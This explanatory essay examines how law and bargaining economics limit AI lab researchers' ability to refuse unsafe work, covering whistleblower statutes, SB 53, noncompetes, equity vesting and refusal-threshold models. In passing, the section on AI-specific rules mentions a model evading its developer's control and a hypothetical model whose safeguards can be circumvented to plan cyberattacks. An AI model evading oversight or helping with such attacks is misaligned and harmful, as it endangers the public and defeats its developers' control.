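# How Job Alternatives Limit AI Researchers' Refusal of Unsafe Work

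## Refusing unsafe work, and what the law protects

Conscientious refusal means declining a task one believes is wrong or unsafe, whether or not one then leaves the job. Doctors, engineers and weapons scientists have done it. In artificial intelligence, those in a position to refuse are the researchers and engineers who train, test and release the most capable models at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their judgement matters to outsiders because often only the people who helped create a model can identify the risks it poses, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) observed in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*.

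Someone who objects to a project can decline the task and stay in the job, as when an engineer refuses to strip the safeguards from a model but carries on with her other work. They can ask for a transfer, for example from a team that trains models to break into computer systems to one that builds defences. They can resign, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI in 2024. They can also disclose what they know to outsiders. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by San Francisco Public Press, describes the case of William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 and testified at a Senate hearing that September.

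The same person often both refuses unsafe work and reports it, but these are separate acts. An employee can report a project to a regulator while still working on it, or refuse to work on it without telling anyone outside the organization why. Scholars usually define whistleblowing as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organization, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. *Confidentiality and Whistleblowing* (Moberly, 2018) adopts this definition, which does not include refusal. Most statutes also cover disclosure but not refusal, so a researcher who only refuses has far less legal protection than one who reports.

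A few terms from the economics of employment help in working out what a worker and an employer could each lose from a refusal. The *outside option* is the best situation a worker can get if the present job ends, counting pay, work, location and legal status. The *exit cost* is everything the worker loses by leaving or being dismissed, minus whatever the next job makes up for. If a researcher would forfeit $1 million in shares by leaving, and a rival lab offers a grant worth $700,000 to compensate, her exit cost on shares alone is $300,000. Six months without pay or a forced move abroad would add to that. The *replacement cost* is what the employer loses in time, money and quality by getting the work done without the worker who refused. This cost is close to zero if a colleague can finish the job by Friday. A *credible refusal* is one the worker would keep to if the employer answered "do it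 or go".

Four things in particular can raise an AI researcher's exit cost:

- A noncompete is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time. Where courts enforce it, the leaver may have to sit out of the field.
- Vesting is the schedule on which granted shares or options become the employee's own. Whoever leaves early usually forfeits the rest.
- Specialized skills can cut either way. Firm-specific skills are worth more at the present employer than at any other, while skills that every large lab wants improve the outside option.
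- A sponsored visa is a work permit that depends on employment with a named employer, so losing the job can mean losing the right to stay in the country.

Dismissal law also affects how much a worker loses by refusing unsafe work. If she is dismissed for refusing, she loses less when her employer must reinstate or compensate her.

### Dismissal at will, and dismissal for a reason

Most private employment in the United States is *at will*, which means either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute, a contract or a recognised public policy rules out that reason. (Only Montana requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period.) A lab in San Francisco can therefore dismiss a researcher for declining a lawful assignment without showing that the assignment was sensible or that the refusal did any harm. Every American legal protection for refusing work is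 an exception to this rule, so a researcher who refuses has to find one that covers the refusal.

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 requires an employer that dismisses an employee with at least two years' service to show a fair reason, such as conduct or redundancy. A tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient for dismissal. Refusing an instruction counts as conduct. The tribunal will consider whether the instruction was lawful and reasonable, what reasons the employee gave for refusing, and whether the employer warned her or considered other work. The Employment Rights Act 2025 reduces the two-year requirement to six months from January 1, 2027.

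A researcher with three years' service at Google DeepMind in London can at least argue, if dismissed for refusing work, that the dismissal was unfair, an argument her counterpart in San Francisco lacks. She might still lose. An employer can often dismiss fairly if it listens and offers alternatives but the employee still flatly refuses a lawful and reasonable instruction. Even when employees win, tribunals seldom order reinstatement.

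### Refusing to break the law

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, protects one kind of refusal by statute. Section 1102.5(c) of its Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, forbids retaliation against an employee for "refusing to participate in an activity that would result in ..." of a statute or regulation. Subdivision (b) forbids retaliation for disclosing information to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with power to investigate, if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a violation of law. Subdivision (c) does not include the "reasonable cause to believe" wording.

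Courts have required more of employees who refuse to take part in an activity than of those who disclose one. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the California Court of Appeal reversed a jury's award of almost $300,000 to a county employee for retaliation. Oncidi explains in *Employee Failed To Present Sufficient Evidence At Trial To Support Retaliation Claim* that an employee suing under subdivision (c), which covers refusal, must show that the activity actually would have broken a statute, rule or regulation, and that a judge decides that question. CDF Labor Law (2025) describes a later case in which an employee had misread the Equal Pay Act when he complained of a violation. The appeal court still held that subdivision (b), which covers disclosure, could protect him, since an employee may be mistaken about the law, the facts or both.

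A California researcher who reasonably but wrongly believes that a training run is illegal is protected under this section if she reports it to her director, but not if she refuses to run it. To be protected when she refuses, she has to be right about the law, but the law in this field is new and lawyers disagree about it.

Judges have also made an exception to at-will employment, usually called wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. In the leading California case, *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the state supreme court let an employee sue an oil company that he said had fired him for refusing to take part in price-fixing. California courts have since required that the policy be based on a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation, so the exception does not cover a refusal based only on private conscience.

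A New Jersey case of the same year, *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*, is much closer to the AI researcher's situation. Grace Pierce, a physician who directed research at the company, objected to developing a liquid drug for infants and others because it contained a high dose of saccharin, then a suspected carcinogen. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. New Jersey's supreme court accepted that a dismissal can violate a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code might sometimes be the source of that mandate. But it ruled against her because no law forbade the research, human trials could not begin without the Food and Drug Administration's permission, and it would not let one researcher block a project on grounds of conscience. An AI researcher who made the same argument would have a weaker case in one respect, because the field has no licensing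 board and no professional code of comparable standing. Her case might be stronger in another respect, because the court relied partly on the need for regulatory permission, and no American agency has to approve a new AI model before its release.

Two states have since written broader rules. New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 covers employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or welfare. New York goes further. Since January 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected employees who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Because the danger ground applies even to lawful work, this rule comes nearest, of the American rules discussed here, to protecting a researcher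 who thinks a legal project is dangerous. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, in December 2025, the state left employee protection to its existing statute, San Francisco Public Press reported.

It is hard to say how far section 740 would reach. Its phrase "substantial and specific" fits a general fear of where AI research is heading less well than it fits a model that has just helped testers design a pathogen. Bullock and Arnold expect the same phrase in a federal bill to exclude highly speculative future harms. Location may also limit the section's reach, because the large American labs have offices in New York but most of their headquarters are in California.

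### Refusing work that is dangerous to the worker

American federal law gives employees a right to refuse dangerous work, but it is of little use to AI researchers because it covers immediate danger to the employee, and the danger they worry about would fall on other people, perhaps years later. A regulation under the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees who refuse in good faith to expose themselves to a condition that a reasonable person would see as a real danger of death or serious injury. There must be no time to go through the usual enforcement channels, and the employee must, if possible, have first asked the employer to fix the condition. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), in which two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, days after a colleague had fallen through it to his death.

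The equivalent British law is a little broader. Under the Employment Rights Act, it is automatically unfair to dismiss an employee, however short their service, for taking appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger that he reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), which involved a chef who had refused to cook food he thought unfit to eat, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public. A researcher who refused to release a model that she believed would give its users dangerous help the next morning could at least cite this case. Someone objecting to early-stage research would have difficulty showing that the danger was imminent.

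British law on protected disclosures, introduced by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, has no such limit. It covers a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several problems, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger does not have to be imminent or illegal. Telling her own employer is enough, and again she needs no minimum length of service.

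But this protection covers the disclosure, not the refusal. Suppose a researcher writes to her manager that a model will help people make pathogens, refuses to work on it, and is dismissed. The dismissal is automatically unfair if the tribunal finds that the warning was the main reason for it. If the main reason was her refusal, she has to rely on an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the Court of Appeal confirmed that an employer may separate a disclosure from an employee's conduct in making it, and an employer would presumably try to separate a warning from a refusal in the same way. Even so, she is better off having put the danger in writing than if she had only refused.

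### Rules written for AI

Bullock and Arnold use a hypothetical case to show why general whistleblower law fits AI badly. A company's routine safety test finds that its new model can, with some effort to get around its safeguards, plan and carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its own employees consider easy to evade, publicly misstates the test results, and goes ahead with the model. Writing in mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was unlawful. An employee who reported it or refused to help therefore could not count on protection under a statute limited to lawbreaking.

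The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has since added protections for some employees who report unsafe AI work. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that the developer's work creates a catastrophic risk and so puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", or that the developer has broken the Act's safety rules. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident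 of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case runs, which could matter a good deal to someone whose shares are about to vest.

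Critics have focused on who the law leaves out. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so most engineers do not qualify, and late amendments removed contractors. San Francisco Public Press also reported that the law mostly protects warnings only after harm has happened, but this seems too strong. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve actual harm, but the Act uses that term to define which employees it covers. Those employees may report a danger, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes harm that has not yet happened. The high threshold for catastrophic risk is the more serious limit. The tens of millions of dollars in Bullock and Arnold's example would fall far below it, although an attack on infrastructure that injured more than 50 people would meet it.

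SB 53 has no clause on refusing work, but it may protect some refusals indirectly. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework therefore violates state law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If a framework requires an outside evaluation before release and a manager orders a researcher to ship the model without one, refusing would look like refusing to take part in a violation of a statute. Section 1102.5(c) protects that kind of refusal for every employee, not only safety staff. The same reasoning would apply to someone who declined to write a materially false statement about the company's compliance. This is an inference from the two texts, and no court has held it. The company also writes the framework and can amend it, provided that it publishes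 the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A researcher who refuses work that complies with the framework because she thinks the framework is too weak is refusing lawful work as an at-will employee, without this protection.

Federal efforts to override state AI laws could affect workers' protections. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. In June 2026, two House members released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft includes its own whistleblower protections, but it is unclear whether the freeze would apply to the employment sections of SB 53.

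The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any company, regardless of how much computing power the company uses. They could report violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, members of Congress and supervisors, among others. A successful claimant would get reinstatement, double back pay and damages, and no contract could waive these rights.

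The bill is not law. When last updated in June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no action after the bill was referred to committee. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered this route the proposal's best chance of a vote. The proposal was still pending when they wrote in August, and Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December.

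The bill also would not protect refusal. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, list this among the bill's gaps and note that federal civil servants are already protected when they refuse unlawful orders. They suggest an amendment to cover an employee who disobeys a directive that she reasonably believes would require breaking federal law or an AI-related state law. That would fix the problem in *Nejadian*, where an honest mistake about the law defeated the claim, but it would not help a researcher who concedes that the work is legal and thinks it dangerous. The bill would help her only if she had also warned her supervisor about the danger, since she could then argue that the warning, rather than the refusal, contributed to her dismissal. The paper also identifies two gaps that directly affect what a researcher loses by leaving. The bill does not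 explicitly include unvested equity among its remedies or explicitly bar employers from interfering with an employee's immigration status.

Similar laws give some reason for caution about even the protections for disclosure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud, has the same employee-friendly test of causation as the AI bill. Moberly reviewed more than 700 administrative decisions under it and found that employees won 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of those that reached an administrative law judge. These figures are old, and they partly reflect narrow definitions of who was covered. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. The AI bill would leave a similar gap, because researchers at an independent organisation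 that tests a lab's models in partnership with it are neither the lab's employees nor its contractors.

Van Loo (2026) argues more generally in *A Public Calling for Private Employees* that American law protects employees most when their reports serve shareholders, as with reports of securities fraud or embezzlement. Refusing to work on a profitable release goes against shareholders' interests.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and since August 2, 2026 it has covered infringements of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a report that a lab is ignoring a serious danger will often be a report of a breach. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach. If a worker shows that she made a report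 and then suffered a detriment, the employer must prove that the two were unconnected. The directive also protects workers who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, which neither SB 53 nor the American bill would do.

The directive creates no right to refuse work. Each country's employment law governs refusal, and German law gives real support to employees who refuse. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court ruled on a doctor in pharmaceutical research who would not work on an anti-nausea drug because it might also keep soldiers fighting after exposure to radiation in a nuclear war. The research was legal, but the court held that an employer must consider an employee's serious conflict of conscience when assigning work, whether or not the employee's view is objectively correct, and should look for other work for the employee.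 If the employer has no other suitable work, it may still dismiss the employee.

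## Bargaining theory: when a refusal is credible

The law doesn't protect most refusals of lawful work, so whether a researcher can keep refusing usually depends on what she and her employer would each lose if neither gave way. Economists have studied standoffs like this since the 1950s, mostly over prices and wages. Their methods also apply to refusals if we are willing to assign a value to acting on one's conscience.

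### One researcher, one task

Let *m* be the moral cost of complying, meaning the smallest payment that the researcher would feel made up for doing the work. Let *L* be her exit cost and *p* the chance that she is dismissed for refusing. If she refuses, she loses *L* with probability *p* and otherwise keeps her job without doing the task, so her expected loss is *pL*. She will refuse if this is less than the *m* she would lose by complying, that is, if *m* > *pL*.

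Suppose her manager then answers "do it or go". Dismissal is now certain if she keeps refusing, so she holds out only if *m* > *L*. Someone whose moral cost lies between *pL* and *L* will refuse at first and give in when pressed. Some people would refuse certain work whatever they stood to lose, so their *m* is in effect infinite. The exit costs created by contracts, shares and visas matter for everyone else.

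The condition for trying assumes that the employer might dismiss her without giving her a last chance to comply, as most American employers are allowed to do. If managers always give a warning first, she can object, see how they react, and back down if she has to, though objecting will create some ill will.

If she does hold out, the employer has to accommodate her or get the work done without her. It will accommodate her if replacing her would cost more, and that depends on what she wants. Postponing a release until outsiders have tested the model may cost weeks of revenue. A transfer is much cheaper. A colleague takes over the task whether the employer moves her or dismisses her, but if it moves her, it keeps the rest of her work. Most employers should therefore grant the transfer, unless they fear many similar requests. A lone refusal is much more likely to get the researcher off the project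 than to change it.

Managers can estimate *L* fairly well, since the company wrote her contract, granted her shares and perhaps sponsored her visa. They know much less about *m*. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 40% chance she would hold out, and that replacing her would cost $3 million. An ultimatum then costs the company $1.2 million on average, so accepting a $1 million delay would be better. This uncertainty helps researchers who would have given in, but only as long as managers have seen enough people hold out to take the possibility seriously.

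### Three researchers with the same objection

An invented example shows how the parts of exit cost add up. Three researchers each put the moral cost of a task at $1.0 million. Each has $2.0 million in unvested equity, earns $50,000 a month, and faces a 50% chance of dismissal if she refuses. If dismissed, Researcher A could join a rival after two months without pay, and the rival would replace 80% of her equity. B has a noncompete that would keep her out of work and unpaid for six months, and her new employer would replace only 50% of her equity. C is in A's position except that she holds a sponsored visa. If she loses her job, she has a 20% chance of having to leave the country, which would cost her $4 million.

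| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity the rival does not replace | $0.4M | $1.0M | $0.4M |
| Months without pay | $0.1M | $0.3M | $0.1M |
| Expected loss from leaving the country | none | none | $0.8M |
| Exit cost, *L* | $0.5M | $1.3M | $1.3M |
| Expected loss from refusing, *pL* | $0.25M | $0.65M | $0.65M |
| Tries refusing? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holds out against an ultimatum? | Yes | No | No |

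All three try refusing, because *pL* is below $1.0 million for each, but only A holds out. A would refuse even if dismissal were certain. B and C would stop trying once the chance of dismissal passed about 77%.

If B's employer had to pay her during the six-month noncompete, her exit cost would fall by $0.3 million to $1.0 million. She would then be indifferent between leaving and giving in, and a slightly better offer from the rival would make her prefer to leave. Without paid leave, the rival would have to replace more than 65% of her equity before she preferred leaving to giving in. Abolishing the noncompete might help her less than requiring her employer to pay her while it lasts. If it were abolished and she spent two months without pay, as A does, her exit cost would be $1.1 million, assuming the rival still replaced only half her equity. Most of B's exit cost is lost equity, but in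 practice the noncompete may increase that loss, since a rival may offer less to someone who cannot start for six months. Real grants also vest in instalments, so a researcher's exit cost can change from one month to the next.

C could hold out if her chance of having to leave the country fell below 12.5%. That chance depends largely on how long the government gives her to find a new sponsor. In the table, a 20% chance of losing $4 million counts the same as a certain loss of $0.8 million, but many people would pay more than $0.8 million to avoid that risk. If C is one of them, her true exit cost is higher than B's.

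A legal claim lowers exit cost by the chance of winning multiplied by the award. At the 6.5% success rate that Moberly found before administrative law judges, even a $2 million award would take only $130,000 off B's exit cost, and she would still give in. (This ignores settlements.)

### Bluffs and commitments

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* why B's refusal fails. The other side can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would be in the interest of the person making it. Game theorists therefore reason backwards. They work out what each party would do at the last step, after the ultimatum, and discard any plan that relies on someone acting against her own interest then. The remaining plans form a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*.

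A researcher can try to change what she would do at the last step. In bargaining theory, a *commitment* is an action that irreversibly limits a person's later choices. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that commitments are hard to make, and a researcher has few available. She might publicly pledge never to help remove a model's safeguards. She could still give in, but she would then also look like someone who breaks her word. B's moral cost is $300,000 less than her exit cost, so a pledge would make her refusal credible only if breaking it would cost her more than $300,000.

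Employers also take public positions, for instance by announcing a release date. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a model by Vincent Crawford in which both sides commit to demands before they know how hard it will be to back down. The two sides sometimes deadlock, and making it harder to back down does not necessarily make deadlock rarer. A public pledge can therefore end in a dismissal that neither the researcher nor her employer wanted.

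### When a better outside offer changes the deal

The refusal model has a sharp threshold. Cutting B's exit cost from $1.3 million to $1.1 million doesn't change her answer to an ultimatum, but cutting it to $0.9 million does. Some bargaining models have no such threshold, and economists have argued about which version is right.

The usual starting point is *Nash bargaining*, named after the mathematician John Nash. Each side has a disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over those payoffs. When the parties are dividing money and each cares only about the amount, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains after both payoffs are subtracted. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $3.0 million a year to a lab that would get nothing without her, and a rival offers her $1.0 million.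 If the rival's offer is her disagreement payoff, $2.0 million remains to be split, and she earns $1.0 million plus half of that, or $2.0 million. If the rival raises its offer to $1.4 million, her pay rises to $2.2 million, so she gains fifty cents for each extra dollar offered, even though she never leaves.

Whether the rival's offer counts as the worker's disagreement payoff depends on how the talks could fail. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analysed two versions of a game in which the parties take turns making offers. In the first, they settle because delay leaves them worse off. In the second, they settle because the talks might collapse. Both versions lead to Nash's solution as these pressures become very small, but with different disagreement payoffs. In the first, the disagreement payoff is what each party receives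 while the talks continue, and in the second it is what each would be left with if they collapsed. A job offer that the worker could take up whenever she chose is not the disagreement payoff in either version.

Suppose two people are dividing a dollar, and each values a dollar in the next round at 95 cents now. Whoever receives an offer can reject it and make the next one. If the proposer always ends up with a share *x*, then waiting is worth 0.95*x* to the responder. The proposer has to offer that much and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − 0.95*x*, which gives the proposer about 51 cents and the responder about 49. Now suppose the responder could take a job elsewhere worth 40 cents. She may threaten to take it unless she gets more than 49, but the proposer can ignore the threat because she would lose by leaving. If the job is worth 60 cents, the proposer has to offer her 60.

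Under the *outside option principle*, an outside option changes the deal only if it beats what the worker would otherwise negotiate with her current employer. In *Outside Options*, Muthoo (2009) uses the example of an academic who is negotiating pay with her university while holding a fixed offer from another. An offer below the salary she would have negotiated anyway does not raise her pay, while a better offer raises it only to the level of that offer.

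Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle in *An Outside Option Experiment* and found that it predicted behavior better than the conventional method, which treats the outside option as the disagreement payoff. Later experiments suggest that people use their bargaining position less than theory predicts. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn the amounts they would receive if they failed to agree. In about a quarter of cases, one person's amount was more than half of the total at stake, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Participants still responded less to their position than theory predicts. A researcher with excellent alternatives may likewise ask for less than she could get. None of these games involved a moral objection, though, and people may be less willing to compromise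 on their conscience than to split money equally.

The condition for holding out, *m* > *L*, is the outside option principle applied to one task. The researcher gets the value of her job minus *m* if she stays and complies, or minus *L* if she leaves, so her outside option matters at the ultimatum only if leaving is better. Her earlier decision whether to object is closer to the version with a risk of collapse, because an impatient executive might dismiss her at any point. Every reduction in *L* therefore makes objecting a little safer. Lower exit costs should increase objections fairly steadily, but change the outcome of an ultimatum only for people near the threshold. A large workforce with varied moral costs will always include some of these people.

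These results depend on details of the negotiation. In the standard model, nobody can leave without first hearing an offer from the other side, so the employer has a last chance to keep a researcher. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that when a player can instead make a final offer and leave as soon as it is refused, there are several equilibria, and the threat to leave is credible in only some of them. A researcher whose rival offer expires on Friday is in roughly this position. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* reaches a similar result for a worker who goes back to her employer with a better offer. If both sides are patient, she could end up with anything from the value of that offer to the entire surplus, and she may actually leave. In earlier models, nobody carries out the threat to leave, which fits poorly with a field in which researchers do resign.

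### High pay and the cost of dismissal

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) explains why employers might want dismissal to hurt workers when managers cannot fully observe their effort. If a fired worker could immediately find an equally good job, the threat of dismissal would give her no reason to work hard. A firm can give her a reason by paying more than other firms. When every firm does this, none pays more than the rest, but the higher wages lead firms to hire fewer people, and the risk of unemployment gives workers a reason to work hard. Economists call pay set above the market rate for such reasons an *efficiency wage*.

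In their model, a worker makes the effort if the chance of being caught slacking, multiplied by the loss from dismissal, is at least as large as the cost of the effort. Substituting "refusing" for "slacking" gives *pL* ≥ *m*, the condition under which a researcher complies without objecting. The motives are different, and AI labs probably pay well mainly to outbid each other. But the effect of high pay on a worker who is thinking of refusing does not depend on why she is paid well.

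High pay raises a researcher's exit cost only if her next job would pay less, so she would lose little if she could move to an equally generous lab next week. But if she refuses work on moral grounds and every rival lab would ask her to do the same work, joining one would not spare her the moral cost. Unlike an ordinary job-seeker, she might have to move to a university or a nonprofit. Suppose A could avoid the work only by taking a job at $15,000 a month with no equity. She would lose all $2.0 million of her unvested shares and, over two years, another $840,000 in pay. Her exit cost would be $2.84 million rather than $0.5 million, and she would give in. A researcher who objects to one company's carelessness is therefore in a much stronger position than one who objects to something the whole industry does.

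Shapiro and Stiglitz also assume that all workers are alike, so a dismissed worker carries no stigma. Some labs might avoid a researcher known for refusing, which would raise her exit cost, while others that want to look responsible might seek her out, which would lower it.

They also show that firms that would suffer more from a worker's poor performance have more reason to pay her above the market rate. If labs behave the same way, the researchers who are hardest to replace will also tend to have the most to lose if they are dismissed. Labs would be most reluctant to dismiss these researchers, but the researchers would also be more likely to give in to an ultimatum, so being indispensable may not give them the most leverage.

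### Does easy exit drain voice?

Under the refusal model, anything that makes leaving easier strengthens the position of a researcher who objects. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) suggests a drawback. People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (*exit*) or stay and try to change it (*voice*). Hirschman argued that as more of them leave, less discontent is voiced inside. If safety-minded researchers can easily move to a rival or a nonprofit, the lab they leave may end up with nobody who would refuse unsafe work.

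The refusal model gives the same result if it also counts the burden of arguing, such as months of tense meetings. Refusing has an expected cost of *pL* and resigning costs *L*, so refusing instead of resigning saves an expected (1 − *p*)*L*. For A, with a 50% chance of dismissal, that is $250,000. If she would pay $100,000 to avoid the argument, she still stays and argues. A colleague otherwise in the same position, but with an exit cost of only $100,000, would save just $50,000 by arguing, so she resigns. Her refusal would have been more credible than A's, but she never makes it. In a 1974 essay, reprinted in 1980 and also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman revised his earlier assumption that exit is nearly free and voice always costly. People who find it worthwhile to speak up may do so even when leaving is easy.

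Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) shows how both effects can hold at once. An organization's leaders and members share a benefit worth 1, which both lose if the members leave. Members can organize, at some loss to themselves. If they organize, they and the leaders divide the gains by Nash bargaining. If they don't, the leaders offer them just enough to keep them from leaving.

Suppose the leaders and the members would each get 0.2 after a split. Members receive 0.2 if they don't organize and 0.5 if they do, so organizing gains them 0.3. If members could instead get 0.6 by leaving, they would receive 0.6 without organizing and 0.7 with it, a gain of 0.1. If organizing itself involves a loss of 0.15, members with poor alternatives organize and members with good ones do not. After subtracting that loss, the members who organize end up with 0.35, while those who don't get 0.6.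 In this example, easier exit reduces voice but also leads the leaders to treat the members better.

In Gehlbach's model, all members want the same thing, and leaders can keep them only by providing it. A lab, however, could respond to the threat of departures by raising pay, which might satisfy most researchers without making any project safer. Gehlbach also notes that if members differed, leaders might choose to let some of them leave. A lab whose researchers mostly like the work could lose the few who object and carry on much as before, which is the outcome Hirschman feared.

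In the model, members are also more likely to organize when a mass departure would hurt the leaders more. If the leaders in the example would get nothing after a split, members with good alternatives would gain 0.2 by organizing, so they would now do it. Leaders usually gain by suppressing voice, but not always by suppressing exit, because people who cannot leave have more reason to organize. A lab might therefore prefer to let a critic leave on generous terms, perhaps in return for her silence.

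In *Taking Voice Seriously*, written about fifty years after Hirschman's book, Schoppa similarly argues that people with limited ways out are more likely to act together, and that leaders learn from their complaints where they have gone too far. Schoppa expects leaders to respond when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, with the worst results in between. Many AI researchers seem to be in between. They can leave, but they would have to give something up, and how much varies greatly among colleagues.

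### Refusing together

Researchers who could not hold out alone may be able to as a group, because the cost of replacing them rises faster than the number who refuse. If one member of a five-person team refuses to run a test, the other four can cover for her, but if four refuse, the company has to bring in people who do not know the system, which delays the release. Suppose it costs $0.1 million to replace one person's work, $0.5 million for two, $2 million for three and $5 million for four, and the project change they want would cost $3 million. The company then gives way only if at least four refuse. If AI systems could do more of the team's work, replacement costs would fall and it would take more refusals to change the company's decision.

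Each refusal also makes the next one safer, since a company is less likely to dismiss several people than one. Suppose each refuser's chance of dismissal is 90% if she refuses alone, 70% if two refuse, 50% if three do, 30% if four do and 10% if all five do. Everyone again has a moral cost of $1.0 million, but their exit costs differ.

| Exit cost | Others who must refuse before she will | Her expected loss when she joins |
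|---|---|---|
| $0.5M | 0 | $0.45M |
| $1.3M | 1 | $0.91M |
| $1.8M | 2 | $0.90M |
| $3.0M | 3 | $0.90M |
| $9.0M | 4 | $0.90M |

The researcher with the lowest exit cost refuses by herself. That makes it worthwhile for the second to join, then the third, until all five have refused. If the second researcher's noncompete were four unpaid months longer, her exit cost would rise by $200,000. With one other person refusing, her expected loss would be $1.05 million, so she would wait for someone else to refuse too. The third researcher would be waiting for two others, so only the first would refuse, and the company could replace her work for $0.1 million. Social scientists call this a *threshold* or *cascade* model. It implies that a small change in one person's contract can sometimes decide what a whole team does, and that two teams with almost the same views can behave very differently.

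In a real lab, nobody knows her colleagues' thresholds for refusing, so even a team whose members would all refuse together may stay silent. Each member also has a selfish reason to wait, because if four others are enough to change the project, the fifth gets the result without the risk. Colleagues could address the fear of refusing alone by confidentially signing a pledge that takes effect only when, say, four have signed.

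An employer can also stop refusals from spreading. It can quietly transfer the researcher who would have refused first, which respects her conscience and removes the person the others were waiting for. It can also deal with refusers one at a time. Dismissing all four would cost the company more than changing the project, so an ultimatum to the whole group would be a bluff. An ultimatum to the second researcher alone is believable, because losing one more person costs little. Her exit cost is higher than her moral cost, so she gives in. The company can then replace the work of the remaining three refusers for less than it would cost to change the project.

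Formal theory offers little help in predicting how such a contest ends. Gehlbach simply assumes that members coordinate whenever organizing would make them better off. The game of alternating offers has a single solution for two players, but Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a three-player version in which any division can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

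## Employment contracts: noncompetes, paid leave and gag clauses

In the invented example, Researcher B gave in to an ultimatum partly because a noncompete would have kept her out of work for six months. Some researchers at Google DeepMind in London have signed similar contracts. In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing former employees, that six-month noncompetes were common among people working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and that some senior staff had to wait a year. Google typically keeps paying them during this period. According to HR Grapevine (2025), the length of the paid period depends on the person's seniority and how important their work is to Gemini.

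Google said its contracts were in line with the market and that it used noncompetes selectively to protect sensitive work. Former staff complained that a year is far too long in AI, because few rivals will hold a job open for that long. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair over their notice periods and noncompetes. Microsoft was hiring from DeepMind at the time, so he was hardly neutral, but his account fits what other former staff told Business Insider.

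Paid leave makes up for only part of what a researcher loses while waiting out a noncompete. Suppose she could earn $50,000 a month at a rival, half in salary and half in shares, but DeepMind pays her only the $25,000 salary while she waits. A year of this would cost her $300,000, as much as six months without pay. She would also fall a year behind in a field where a model can be obsolete within months.

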